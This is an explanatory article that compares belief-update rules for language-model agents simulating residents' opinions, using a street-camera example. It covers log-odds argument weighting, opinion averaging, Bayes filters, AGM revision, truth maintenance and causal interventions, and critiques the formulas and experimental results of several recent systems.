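A language model extracts every persuasive point in the message, including anecdotes and rhetorical questions, and labels each claim +1 if it supports the proposition or −1 if it opposes it. In an audit of 100 single arguments, the model found at least one claim in 97 and labeled the strongest claim correctly in 94. It split 20 of the arguments into several claims, each of which can then count separately.

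Each claim gets a strength between 0 and 1. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues tested two ways of setting it against people's ratings of argument quality. Strengths from a language model had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.089), while those from a smaller model trained on such ratings had a correlation of 0.72. The test arguments came from the same family of data as the smaller model's training data, so it might do worse on arguments about a local camera scheme.

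The software then uses embeddings to compare the new claim with stored claims on the same side. If two are too similar, it keeps the stronger one active and archives the other, which researchers can still read but which no longer affects the stance. With this step on, repeating an equivalent claim three or five times left the stance unchanged. The cut-off for "too similar" varied between experiments, from a cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.85, so a claim that counts as new evidence under one cut-off could count as a duplicate under another.

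The software turns the stance into one of ten instructions about how strongly to argue. It adds some of the active arguments, keeping the two sides in the same proportion as in memory, and the generator writes the reply. In a separate check, a judge model's scores for the replies closely followed the stored stances.

### The rule and a worked case

The agent starts with seed arguments, which serve as its prior opinion. Let $p_i$ be +1 or −1 for the side an argument supports, and let $s_i$ be its strength. The weight $g_i$ is the anchoring setting $a$ for a seed argument and the uptake setting $u$ for a later one. The rule adds up all active arguments and converts the total $L$ into a stance $S$:

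$$L=\sum_i p_i\ln(1+s_i g_i),\qquad S=\frac{2}{1+e^{-L}}-1.$$

If $L$ is the log-odds of a probability $P$, then $S$ is just $2P-1$, so even odds give a stance of 0.

For example, a resident might start with three arguments for cameras, each with a strength of 0.8, and an anchoring of 0.7. Each argument adds $\ln(1.56)$, or 0.44, and the total of 1.33 gives a stance of 0.58. The resident then hears two arguments against cameras, each with a strength of 0.9. These lower the stance to 0.34 if the uptake is 0.4, or to 0.03 if it is 1. A researcher who disagrees with the result can look through the five arguments to find the one that caused it.

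An argument multiplies the odds for its side by $1+s_i g_i$. When the strength and the setting are both at most 1, no argument can more than double the odds. That limit is reasonable for remarks in a debate but too low for proof. If the council published proof that the cameras had never been switched on, it could still only double the odds, as a well-written complaint could.

### Why the rule is not Bayesian

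Like Bayes' rule, the Belief Engine's rule adds up evidence in log-odds, but it uses a rating of argument quality in place of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the belief is true with how probable it is if the belief is false. Suppose a camera company sends the resident an excellent leaflet. The company would have sent an equally good leaflet whether or not its cameras worked, so a Bayesian would barely change their belief, but the Belief Engine would count the leaflet's arguments at nearly full strength.

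Under the rule, a supporting argument can't count against the proposition either. If the council has had a year to make its case for cameras and offers only one weak argument, a Bayesian might become more doubtful, but the rule still adds a little support.

The settings $a$ and $u$ are also not probabilities. Researchers choose them to make an agent more or less persuadable, and Bayes' rule does not determine their values. An earlier abstract of *Belief Engine* called the formula a "simple Bayesian log-odds rule". In the revised paper, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues say more cautiously that "Bayesian" refers to the form of the sum. Support for even that form is limited, because when they replayed human discussions, adding evidence directly to the stance predicted people's final opinions about as well as adding it in log-odds.

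Another problem is that pieces of evidence may not be independent. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues ran 500 debates with GPT-5.4-mini, changing one part of the system at a time. Storing each reason in a message separately, rather than the whole message as one record, reduced the two agents' final disagreement by 1.09 on a scale from 0 to 2. The extractor found an average of 6.34 claims per message, so an agent received several times as many pieces of evidence from the same text.

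In these debates, the supporting agent started with a stance of +0.75 and an uptake of 0.2. Under the formula, a message against the proposition lowers the stance to +0.71 if it counts as one argument with a strength of 0.85, but to +0.46 if it counts as six such arguments and none of them are merged. The six arguments may be different enough to pass the duplicate check and still all depend on one doubtful statistic.

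In these debates, the number of arguments that got through clearly mattered, but replacing their graded strengths with a single fixed value had no clear effect on the final disagreement. The estimate was close to zero with a wide interval (−0.37 to 0.24), so the weight given to each argument may or may not have mattered.

### What uptake and anchoring change

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues tested the two settings in 15-round debates on compulsory voting. The agent started with arguments in favour, and a scripted opponent gave arguments against. They tried five values of each setting, from 0.2 to 1.0, with three language models and five runs per value.

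In the uptake test, every agent had an anchoring of 0.7 and started with a stance of about +0.93. The GPT-4o-mini agent ended at +0.81 with an uptake of 0.2 and at −0.49 with an uptake of 1. The other two models moved further at the highest uptake. Qwen 3.5 9B ended at −0.96 and Gemma 4 E4B at −0.99. In the anchoring test, uptake stayed at 0.4, and the GPT-4o-mini agent ended at −0.37 with an anchoring of 0.2 and at +0.80 with an anchoring of 1. The other models followed the same pattern.

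Much of this follows arithmetically from the update formula. Converted back to log-odds, the GPT-4o-mini agent's belief fell by about 1.0 at the lowest uptake and 4.4 at the highest. An argument with a strength of 0.8 moves the total by 0.15 at the lowest setting and 0.59 at the highest, so both drops correspond to about seven more arguments against than for. The test is useful for showing that the program applies its formula through a long conversation, but it doesn't show how agents change their minds. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues themselves say that the stance changes largely reflect the rule by design.

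The results differ between models. By the same calculation, Qwen's corresponds to about 12 more arguments against than for, and Gemma's to about 15. One possible reason is that the rule gives an agent's own later arguments the same weight $u$ as its opponent's. When the stance drops below zero, the software instructs the generator to argue against the proposition. Those new arguments can enter the memory as further evidence against it, so the agent could push its own stance to an extreme.

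In this rule, the anchoring $a$ affects only the seed arguments. It changes where the agent starts but doesn't make it resist later arguments, so the name makes the anchoring test easy to misread. Eight seed arguments of equal strength that produce a stance of +0.93 at an anchoring of 0.7 would produce about +0.49 at 0.2 and +0.97 at 1. The opponent's arguments then moved the agent's log-odds by roughly 1.9 at an anchoring of 0.2 and 2.2 at 1, so the strongly anchored agent moved at least as far as the other one. Its stance changed less because stances close to +1 hardly move when the log-odds change.

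These runs also used an older version of the program, which kept a running total. When a stronger argument replaced a near-duplicate, the program left the total unchanged. The revised version recalculates the total from the active arguments, as the formula requires, so repeating the runs with it might change the exact numbers.

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues also combined the settings into two characters, an open-minded agent ($u=0.4$, $a=0.2$) and a stubborn one ($u=0.1$, $a=0.8$). The characters debated ten topics from starting stances of +0.75 and −0.75, with three runs for each pairing. On austerity, two open-minded agents closed 1.44 of the 1.5 points between them, while two stubborn agents closed 0.45. On whether homeopathy does more harm than good, the open-minded pair closed 0.52 points and the stubborn pair 0.10. Open-minded agents arguing about homeopathy converged only slightly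 more than stubborn agents arguing about austerity. A researcher who wants a moderately open resident can't just choose $u=0.4$, because the effect depends on which arguments the models produce for each topic.

### Averaging opinions in SCIOMIND

An older approach leaves out the arguments and averages people's opinions. In the DeGroot model of 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. The Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990 adds stubbornness by constantly pulling each person towards their initial opinion.

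Averaging and adding evidence can give different results. Suppose a resident with no view on a question hears from two neighbours who each think a claim is 70% likely. The average is 70%. But if each neighbour started at 50% and reached 70% from separate evidence, Bayes' rule gives 84%. Averaging fits better if both neighbours read the same article. But averaging also has a problem with repetition, because the same neighbours shift the resident's belief again in every round, even when they have learned nothing new.

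Yang, Zhu and colleagues use an averaging rule in SCIOMIND, their simulation of policy debates. An agent with stance $b$ moves to

$$b'=(1-\rho)\big[(1-\lambda)b+\lambda N\big]+\rho m.$$

Here $N$ is the influence of the agent's neighbours, $m$ is an anchor drawn from its memory, $\lambda$ is its susceptibility and $\rho$ is the strength of the anchor. The social term is

$$N=\sum_j w_j\,\varphi_j\,b_j,\qquad \varphi_j=\max(0,\,1-|b-b_j|),$$

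where the trust weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and $\varphi_j$ discounts neighbours who hold very different views. With $\rho=0$, the rule is a DeGroot model in which agents listen less to people they disagree with. With the anchor fixed at the agent's first stance, it becomes a form of the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

SCIOMIND uses a moving anchor, calculated from a smoothed history of the agent's stances, from relevant memories, or from a mixture of the two. A fixed anchor keeps pulling an agent back for as long as the simulation runs. An anchor based on smoothed history slows a change of mind but does not prevent it, because the anchor eventually reaches the agent's current stance. When $m$ equals $b$, the anchor drops out of the equation and the agent can only settle where $b=N$.

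The agent's personality scores set the strength of the anchor, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.5. Low openness and high conscientiousness make it stronger. Yang, Zhu and colleagues report that agents with high openness and weak anchors changed their opinions three to four times as often as agents with low openness and strong anchors. The formula builds in this difference, because lower openness strengthens the anchor and the anchor limits change.

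### An agent that moves without being influenced

The printed rule can wrongly move an agent towards neutral when no neighbour influences it. Suppose an agent at 0.9 has only one neighbour, at −0.9. They are 1.8 apart, so $\varphi$ is zero and the social term $N$ is zero as well. That zero should mean the neighbour has no influence, but the formula averages it in as if it were a neutral opinion. With no anchor and a susceptibility of 0.3, the agent moves to 0.63, then 0.44, then 0.31.

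A second neighbour at 0.9 doesn't solve the problem. If the agent trusts both equally, $N$ is 0.45, so the agent becomes more moderate even though the only person it listens to agrees with it completely. A designer could fix this by averaging differences instead of positions:

$$b'=b+\lambda\sum_j w_j\,\varphi_j\,(b_j-b).$$

A neighbour with $\varphi_j=0$ then contributes nothing, and the agent stays at 0.9 in both cases.

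Unlike the printed formula, the pseudocode in the appendix divides the social term by the total of the discounted weights, which fixes the case with two neighbours. It also omits the agent's weight on its own current stance, which makes the isolated case worse. An isolated agent's social term is still zero, so if its stance and anchor are both 0.9, its stance falls to between 0.05 and 0.45 in a single step, depending on the anchor's strength.

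This affects the main test of anchoring. Yang, Zhu and colleagues compared a base version of SCIOMIND with an anchored one. Without anchoring, agents from different camps quickly collapsed towards neutral. With it, the variance of their stances was 0.35, and 60% of stances were at least 0.6 from neutral. The researchers attribute the collapse to social averaging, but the zero term may be part of the cause, in which case the anchor was compensating for a fault in the formula.

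The pseudocode has a threshold beyond which agents ignore a neighbour. In most models of this kind, a low threshold preserves separate camps because agents stop listening to one another. Yang, Zhu and colleagues found instead that low thresholds reduced polarisation and that thresholds above 0.8 increased it. The flaw might also explain this result. If isolated agents drift to neutral, a lower threshold would isolate more of them and make the population look more moderate.

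The case studies differ on whether disagreement lasts. Agents in a simulated debate on the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* continued to disagree, with a variance of 0.36, but only 33% of their messages were negative, compared with 97% of a sample of real posts. In a 43-agent simulation of Australia's social media ban, opinions became much less diverse. Entropy, which measures how evenly the stances are spread over five bands, fell from about 2.3, almost the maximum, to about 1.3.

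Something besides the averaging rule seems to be changing beliefs in the third case study, on the 2024 US election. In one log, an agent's stance on healthcare affordability rose by 2.0 in a single step, from one end of the scale to the other. The rule can't produce a change that large. An agent at −1 is only influenced by neighbours below zero, so the social part can't raise it above 0, and the strongest possible anchor can't raise it above 0.5. The log lists the agent's own response as the cause, and the prompt asks the language model to return new scores for its beliefs. If those scores are stored, the model can override the rule, and readers can't use the formula to predict what an agent will believe next.

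Averaging may still describe groups of language models fairly well. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* found that simple models in which agents partly keep their earlier opinions reproduced the collective results of populations of general-purpose language models. This doesn't show that averaging describes well how one resident responds to an argument.

### Filters over a fixed list of states

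Agents that work on tasks often need beliefs about facts that can change. If the designer can list every possible state of the world, a Bayes filter can keep a probability for each one. It works in two steps. The prediction step allows for what may have happened since the last update, and the correction step applies Bayes' rule to the new observation:

$$\bar b(x')=\sum_x T(x'\mid x,\text{action})\,b(x),\qquad b'(x')\propto Z(o\mid x',\text{action})\,\bar b(x').$$

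$T$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and $Z$ gives the probability of an observation $o$ in each state. The symbol $\propto$ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a maintenance agent is 90% sure that a camera works, and one working camera in ten breaks each month. After a month, the prediction step lowers the probability to 0.81. The agent then sees that the status light is on, as it is for 95% of working cameras and 20% of broken ones. The correction step raises the probability to 0.95. Without the prediction step, it would have risen to 0.98, because the program would have ignored the chance that the camera failed during the month.

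Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, put a filter like this outside a language model. At each step the model receives the current probabilities and a fixed description of the task, but not the history of actions and observations. Two histories that lead to the same probabilities therefore produce the same prompt. They prove that the combined agent's behaviour then depends on the past only through the belief. A bad choice must therefore come from how the model used the belief, but the proof doesn't show that the model makes good choices.

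They compared the filter with two alternatives, and all three used GPT-4o. One agent saw only the latest observation. The other wrote its belief in prose, with estimated probabilities, and was supposed to revise that summary at every step.

The first task was the Tiger problem, a standard test with two doors. Opening the door with the treasure earns 10 points, and opening the one with the tiger loses 100. Listening deducts 1 point and indicates the right door 85% of the time. Opening a door after a single sound has an expected result of $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$ points. Two sounds that agree raise the probability of choosing the right door to 0.97 and the expected result to about +6.7. In the second task, the agent had to break into six computers, each either vulnerable or secure, which makes 64 possible states.

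| Result over 40 runs | Latest observation only | Belief in prose | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: opened the right door | 32 | 32 | 38 |
| Tiger: average score | −12.00 | −12.00 | 3.06 |
| Computers: average score | −5.40 | 7.87 | −2.80 |
| Computers: share broken into | 32.5% | 40.8% | 42.1% |

On Tiger, the agent with the filter listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door, and the other two never listened. This wasn't a fair comparison of probabilities and prose, because the prompts for the other two agents omit the fact that the sound is right 85% of the time, whereas the filter's probabilities already include it. The prose agent also opened a door on its first turn in every run, so it never had the chance to revise its summary. Its recorded beliefs score the same as an even split between the doors, although it clearly acted on what it had heard. Chattopadhayay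 and Halder's scoring program replaces unreadable beliefs with an even split, which may explain the score.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In a rerun on 25 of the 40 starting conditions, the same filter setup found the right door in 21 (84%), compared with 95% in the main test. The 95% interval for its average score in the main test runs from −4.41 to 8.24.

On the computer task, the prose agent had the highest average score, but the intervals for all three averages overlap heavily. Its beliefs were also closer to the truth than the filter's, with a Brier score of 0.78 compared with 0.91, where lower is better. Each agent chose its own scans, so their evidence could differ. With the same evidence, an exact filter should be hard to beat. The filter agent did choose more consistently than the prose agent when Chattopadhayay and Halder compared different histories that should lead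 to the same belief.

Switching off parts of the filter confirmed that observations matter. Without the correction step, the agent found the right Tiger door in only one of 25 runs, and in 23 it was still listening when time ran out. Removing the prediction step made little difference, but neither task tests that step properly, because nothing changes in Tiger until the agent opens a door, and the computers in the second task never change state.

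A filter of this kind also needs correct values for $T$ and $Z$. The designer of a door puzzle can write them down, but *PABU* (2026) notes that they are unknown for most agents. It instead has a language model learn to write a short text summary of its progress. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) also keeps beliefs as text, but attaches a word for the degree of uncertainty to each claim so that a doubtful claim doesn't turn into a fact. Both give up the exact calculation. The exact filter is also limited by size, since every extra computer doubles the number of states, and 20 computers would already need more than a million probabilities. It also needs a complete list of states, which nobody has for a resident's opinion of street cameras.

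## Withdrawing a belief and changing what depended on it

Adding up evidence works well when evidence only accumulates, but less well when a source retracts some of it. Suppose the resident thinks there is a 0.2 probability that cameras cut burglary, reads the council's figures for a nearby street, and moves to 0.33. A week later the council retracts the figures because a clerk had copied them from the wrong street. The retraction only removes a reason to think cameras work, so the probability should go back to 0.2. It should not go lower, because the retraction isn't evidence that cameras fail.

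A program that keeps a running total can undo the effect of the retracted figures only if it also recorded how much they added. The revised Belief Engine recalculates each stance from its active arguments, so it could archive the retracted argument and get the right answer. But the resident may have drawn other conclusions from the figures, for example that the street would be safer with cameras, and a sum for one proposition isn't linked to those conclusions. The resident should drop the ones that depended on the figures and keep any that have enough independent support. Researchers worked on this problem long before generative agents existed, and *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) now studies it in language models.

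### The AGM theory

The standard theory dates from 1985 and takes its name from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, survey its history and its use in software. The theory has no probabilities. An agent either accepts a sentence or doesn't, and its beliefs form a set $K$. Write $Cn(K)$ for everything that follows logically from $K$. The agent can change its beliefs in three ways:

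- Expansion, $K+\alpha=Cn(K\cup\{\alpha\})$, adds the sentence $\alpha$ and its consequences, even if the result contradicts itself.
- Contraction, $K-\alpha$, gives up $\alpha$, along with enough other beliefs that $\alpha$ no longer follows. The agent doesn't adopt the opposite.
- Revision, $K*\alpha$, adds $\alpha$ and keeps the whole consistent.

The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

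$$K*\alpha=(K-\neg\alpha)+\alpha.$$

Someone who learns that the cameras record all day first gives up the belief that they don't, then adds the belief that they do. The council's retraction requires only the first step, contraction.

The theory doesn't give a procedure. It lists postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable procedure should meet. For revision, the basic ones are:

| Postulate | What it requires when an agent revises by $\alpha$ |
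|---|---|
| Closure | The result includes everything that follows from it |
| Success | The result includes $\alpha$ |
| Inclusion | The result includes nothing beyond the old beliefs, $\alpha$, and what follows from them together |
| Vacuity | If $\alpha$ doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all |
| Consistency | The result contains no contradiction, unless $\alpha$ is itself one |
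| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same result |

Two supplementary postulates, superexpansion and subexpansion, cover revision by "$\alpha$ and $\beta$". Together they require this revision to give the same result as revising by $\alpha$ and then adding $\beta$, provided $\beta$ is consistent with the beliefs held after revising by $\alpha$.

The postulates rule out needless changes, but they often leave a choice. Suppose the resident believes that the council's figures are sound and that, if they are, cameras cut burglary. If the resident then accepts that cameras don't cut burglary, they must give up one of the two beliefs, and logic alone doesn't determine which. The theory makes this choice using entrenchment, a ranking of sentences by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. Almeida and Casals point out that the theory offers little guidance on where to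 get the ranking. This is a serious gap for an agent that plays a real person, because one resident would stop trusting the figures while another would stop trusting the inference, and an interview that only asks what people believe won't distinguish them.

The success postulate is also a poor fit for simulated people, since it requires the agent to accept whatever it heard last. Later versions of the theory allow an agent to reject new information from a doubtful source. The original postulates don't specify how one revision should affect the next, so an agent can satisfy all of them at every step and still behave erratically over a long conversation.

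Logicians particularly dispute the Recovery postulate for contraction, which requires that an agent that gives up a belief and then takes it back regain everything it lost, or $K\subseteq(K-\alpha)+\alpha$. Suppose the resident reads in a leaflet that a camera caught a burglar on Elm Street, and therefore believes that some camera has caught a burglar. The leaflet turns out to be invented, so the resident gives up both beliefs. A friend then mentions a camera that caught a burglar in another city. Under Recovery, the resident must believe in the Elm Street burglar again. Almeida and Casals report many such counterexamples, but no widely accepted weaker postulate to replace Recovery.

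The theory defines $K$ as a set that includes all its consequences. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) notes that such a set is infinite in all but the simplest cases, so programs cannot store it in full. They use a belief base instead, a finite list of sentences from which they derive the rest when needed. The base also distinguishes beliefs that had their own source from beliefs that the agent only inferred, which the closed set does not.

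### Five beliefs and a retraction

Truth maintenance, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, makes that distinction central. The program stores every belief with its reasons and labels it "in" if at least one reason holds and "out" otherwise. Here are five of the resident's beliefs, with what happens when the council retracts its figures:

| Belief | Reason on record | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|
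| $F$: The council's figures are sound | Council report | Out |
| $I$: The insurer gives a discount on streets with cameras | Insurer's letter | In |
| $C$: Cameras cut burglary | $F$ | Out |
| $S$: Our street would be safer with cameras | $C$ | Out |
| $M$: Cameras would save residents money | $C$, or separately $I$ | In |

The program labels $F$ out, then checks the beliefs that depended on it. $C$ has no other support, so it goes out, and so does $S$, which depends on $C$. $M$ stays in because the insurer's discount still supports it. The resident now has no view on whether cameras cut burglary, since "out" means unsupported, not false. If the council publishes corrected figures that support the same conclusion, $F$ comes back in, and so do $C$ and $S$. The program must trace every belief back to a premise. Otherwise, if the resident also cited the safer street as a reason to think cameras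 cut burglary, $C$ and $S$ would keep supporting each other after the figures were withdrawn.

*PACMI* (2026), which applies the method to agents' memories, also describes a 1986 variant by Johan de Kleer that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it. Here $C$ and $S$ would have the label $\{F\}$, and $M$ would have both $\{F\}$ and $\{I\}$. A researcher then wouldn't have to retract anything to compare the resident's views with and without the figures.

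An AGM contraction of a belief base gives the same result as the table. The base contains $F$, $I$ and the four inferences $F\to C$, $C\to S$, $C\to M$ and $I\to M$. To stop believing $F$, the agent looks for the largest subsets of the base that don't imply $F$. The only one is the base without $F$. The agent can still derive $M$ from it, but not $C$ or $S$.

With a closed set, the result depends on the ranking. $C$ is a member of the set in its own right and doesn't imply $F$, so the resident can give up $F$ and keep $C$. Under the usual entrenchment rule, $C$ survives exactly when the sentence "$F$ or $C$" ranks above $F$. If the resident holds $C$ more firmly than $F$, it will therefore keep $C$ after giving up its only reason for believing it. Some people do keep a conclusion after they stop believing what it was based on, so a designer may want a simulated resident to do the same. But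 this should be a deliberate choice, and a closed set can record that $F$ was the only reason for $C$ only indirectly, through the ranking.

Even with truth maintenance, the program sometimes needs a ranking. If the resident learns that cameras don't cut burglary, the program can trace $C$ back to $F$ and to the inference from $F$, but it still needs a rule for choosing which of the two to drop. A retraction is easier to handle because the council has already said what failed.

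### Kumiho, a memory built on the postulates

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Young Bin Park, 2026) applies AGM directly to an agent's memory. Its system, Kumiho, stores each topic as an item with a series of revisions that can't be altered, and a movable tag marks the current one. When a user who liked warm colours says they now prefer cool ones, Kumiho adds a revision, links it to the one it replaces, and moves the tag. To withdraw a belief without replacing it, Kumiho removes the tag or marks the item as deprecated. The old revision stays on file, so an auditor can still see what the agent believed before.

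The belief base consists of the contents of the tagged revisions, written as triples of item, field and value. Park claims that it satisfies the postulates Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality, as well as Relevance and Core-Retainment, which Sven Ove Hansson proposed for belief bases. Roughly, these last two allow an agent to drop a belief during contraction only if it helped to imply the one the agent is giving up. Whether Kumiho satisfies superexpansion and subexpansion remains open, because it has no entrenchment ranking. Park rejects Recovery because adding a belief back shouldn't silently restore everything once filed with it.

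These results hold for a very weak logic in which every triple is independent of every other. No two triples can contradict each other, so Consistency is easy to satisfy. A store containing "footage deleted after two days" under one item and "footage kept for a year" under another would satisfy it.

The same independence causes a problem for Vacuity. If "prefers warm tones" and "prefers cool tones" don't contradict each other, Vacuity requires the agent to keep both, but Kumiho drops the first. Park treats the two as conflicting when arguing for Vacuity, but relies on distinct triples never conflicting when arguing for Consistency. A rule that each item has only one current value would fix this, but Park says the logic can't express "at most one active preference per topic".

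The proofs of Relevance and Core-Retainment also have a gap. By default, one revision can contain several beliefs, and withdrawing any of them removes the tag from all of them. If a revision records that the council keeps footage for a year and that the police run the cameras, withdrawing the first belief also removes the second, which did nothing to support it. Park concedes that such a belief doesn't help to imply the withdrawn one, but treats being in the same revision as enough of a connection. Both postulates require the removed belief to help imply the withdrawn one. Storing one belief per item, which Park offers as an option, avoids the problem.

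Even with those repairs, the guarantees apply only after a language model has done the most difficult work. The model turns a sentence into a triple, and it may phrase the same belief differently on two occasions. The model or a text search decides which existing item the sentence is about, and the agent must also find any other items that conflict with it. Suppose the store contains the belief that the council deletes footage every week, and the resident hears that police used footage from last March in a trial. Kumiho's formal rules would not flag a conflict.

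Kumiho also does not perform truth maintenance. In Park's example, the choice of an earth-tone palette depends on the preference for warm colours. When the preference changes, the software can list the palette as affected, but the agent decides whether to reconsider it. The palette stays current until the agent does so, whereas Doyle's program would have withdrawn it at once.

Park tested the implementation in 49 scenarios, including ten rapid revisions of one item and a chain of four dependent beliefs, and it passed all of them. The tests check the state of the graph after each operation, so they don't show whether a model can spot a conflict. In the live system, a user's favourite colour changed from blue to black, and Kumiho moved the tag correctly. But a later search still returned both revisions and scored blue above black, 4.70 to 3.27. Kumiho relies on an instruction in the agent's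 prompt to prefer the newer memory. The postulates therefore apply to the tagged store, but the generator receives search results that can include beliefs the store has already replaced.

### When the failure and the conclusion are far apart

The council's retraction was easy to handle because the resident knew what had failed and what depended on it. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test in which an agent has to work out both. The agent publishes software on request and can check anything before publishing it. In one history, it checks a library called grouse, a model called aspen that grouse uses, and a key called onyx that someone used to sign aspen. All three pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that onyx is no longer valid. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. An ordinary memory retrieves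 the note that grouse passed, which was true when the agent wrote it, but retrieves nothing about onyx.

Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, adds one field to each stored verdict, listing the exact versions it depends on. Before the agent reads a verdict, ordinary code follows those links through the whole store. If anything the verdict depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled. This is contraction in the AGM sense, because Tether withdraws the verdict without changing "passed" to "failed". If the agent needs an answer, it runs a new check.

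| Memory | Failing dependents published |
|---|---|
| Separate facts | 62% |
| Separate facts, with the whole store in view | 25% |
| Mem0, a published memory system | 42% |
| Tether | 0.3% |

Tether needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Cancelling every verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks. A model that had all the facts still failed to connect them in 25% of the dangerous cases. This result matters most for designers who hope that longer prompts will solve the problem.

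The 0.3% figure depends on conditions that opinions rarely meet. Users stated each dependency alongside the verdict it supported, and the model that wrote the memory caught 99.8% of them. When the dependencies came up in separate sessions, Tether published 9.4% to 22.1% of the failing dependents. A resident might say in March that cameras are a waste of money and mention the reason in May. Tether also withdraws a verdict if any one of its supports fails. That is right for signed software, where every part must be sound, but it would wrongly withdraw $M$, the belief that cameras save money, which the insurer's letter still supports. A module for opinions would need to record alternative reasons, as Doyle's program does.

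Other systems deal with missing links differently. *PACMI* uses a language model to judge how new evidence bears on old memories, but it takes the links between those memories from annotations and leaves extracting them from text for later work. *TRACE* (2026) uses one model step to propose old memories that a new observation might undermine, and another to check each proposal. For example, a change of destination should cancel an itinerary, but a later chat about train travel shouldn't. *TRACE* doesn't guarantee that it will find every hidden dependency. Recording the reason when the agent forms the belief, as *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends, seems easier than reconstructing it months later.

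### Observing a cause and setting it

Truth maintenance tracks the reasons for a belief, which are different from the causes of what the belief describes. The resident believes that cameras cut burglary because the council said so, but the cause of any reduction may be that burglars avoid being filmed. A planner therefore can't use truth maintenance to predict how the resident would react if the council published its rules on footage. That prediction requires a causal belief graph and a distinction between observation and intervention.

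Suppose the resident thinks that half of all councils are well run, and that 80% of well-run councils publish their rules, compared with 20% of badly run ones. The resident's probability of opposing cameras is 0.2 if a well-run council publishes its rules and 0.5 if a badly run one does. Seeing that the council has published its rules also raises the resident's probability that it is well run from 0.5 to 0.8. The resident's overall probability of opposing cameras is then $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.5=0.26$.

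Now suppose a national law forces every council to publish. The rules are just as public, but their publication no longer says anything about this council, so the probability that it is well run stays at 0.5. Opposition is $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.5=0.35$. Writing $T$ for published rules, $O$ for opposition and $q$ for the quality of the council, the two calculations are

$$P(O\mid T)=\sum_q P(O\mid T,q)\,P(q\mid T),\qquad P(O\mid do(T))=\sum_q P(O\mid T,q)\,P(q).$$

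The "do" marks an intervention, which means deleting every arrow into $T$ in the graph before calculating the effects. An agent that treats a law as an observation would overestimate how much the law persuades people, at least with these numbers.

An agent must also keep hypothetical interventions separate from real ones. If a planner interviewing a simulated resident asks what would happen if the rules were made public, the program should compute the answer on a copy of the belief graph and then discard the copy. Otherwise the resident will leave the interview believing that the rules are already public.

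### The camera example needs a second path

Li and colleagues use this operation in their GenMinds example, where setting transparency to high lowers privacy concern from 0.7 to 0.3 and opposition from 0.7 to 0.2. None of the links they extract from the interview leads into transparency, so observing high transparency would give the same numbers as setting it. The results would differ only if the interviewer also asked what makes a council transparent.

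Privacy concern can't account for the whole fall in opposition, because the probability of opposition would have to be 1.25 higher with the concern than without it ($0.5/0.4$), and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Even if the concern always led to opposition and nothing else did, opposition would fall only to 0.3. If the probability of opposition were 0.85 with the concern and 0.35 without it, opposition would fall to 0.5.

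If the rest comes through crime and public safety, it is easy to find probabilities that fit. Suppose privacy concern and doubt about safety each add 0.5 to the probability of opposition, and nothing else matters. For opposition to fall from 0.7 to 0.2, doubt about safety has to fall from 0.7 to 0.1, since $0.35+0.35=0.7$ and $0.15+0.05=0.2$. Openness about footage would then remove nearly all of the participant's doubt that cameras make the area safer, which seems like a lot to expect from a change in the rules on footage. An interviewer could ask the participant whether it would. The participant might well say no, and the graph would then need correcting.

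Retraction and intervention also affect different parts of such a graph. Setting transparency is an intervention, and it changes the value of a node. If the council retracts its burglary figures, the resident may lose the reason for believing in the arrow from cameras to fewer burglaries. GenMinds has no step for this. A designer could add one by storing reasons with each arrow and removing arrows with no reasons left before calculating the effects of an intervention. The HugAgent format already keeps the interview answers behind each link, but these show that the participant asserted the link, not why they believed it.

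### Belief graphs learned from wildfire evacuations

Building belief graphs from interviews is slow. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) try to learn them from behaviour instead. They used surveys of people who lived through wildfires, including the Kincade fire in California and the Marshall fire in Colorado. The data record what each person observed and did over several steps, with actions such as looking for information, preparing or leaving. The model tracks six yes-or-no beliefs, including "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured".

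At each step, a language model reads the new observation along with each possible earlier answer, yes or no, for each belief. A small trained program turns the language model's internal representations into a score $\phi_i$ for each belief and a score $\phi_{ij}$ for each pair, which says how well the two go together. The probability of a whole combination of beliefs $b_t$, given the previous beliefs and the observation $o_t$, is

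$$P(b_t\mid b_{t-1},o_t)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\phi_i+\sum_{i<j}\phi_{ij}\Big).$$

Six beliefs have 64 combinations, so the program can calculate all of them exactly. It then predicts the person's action from the belief probabilities.

Chen and colleagues trained the model without labels for what anyone believed. During training, a second component estimated a person's beliefs from both the observation and the action the person took. The training rewarded estimates that explained the action, and penalised any gap between these estimates and the beliefs the model predicted from the observation and earlier beliefs alone. The model didn't see the action at test time.

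With the small language model Qwen3-8B, the belief model predicted 84.4% of intermediate actions, each from four options, and 91.6% of final decisions on whether to evacuate. FLARE, the best rival method on the same model, scored 67.9% and 77.6%. Qwen3-8B alone scored 28.0% and 68.9%. Its result on final decisions is a weak baseline, because a program that predicted the same decision for everyone would get exactly the same accuracy and macro-F1 (0.408). The belief model had also trained on the actions of other people in these fires, which Qwen3-8B alone had not, so part of the gap between them comes from training rather than the graph.

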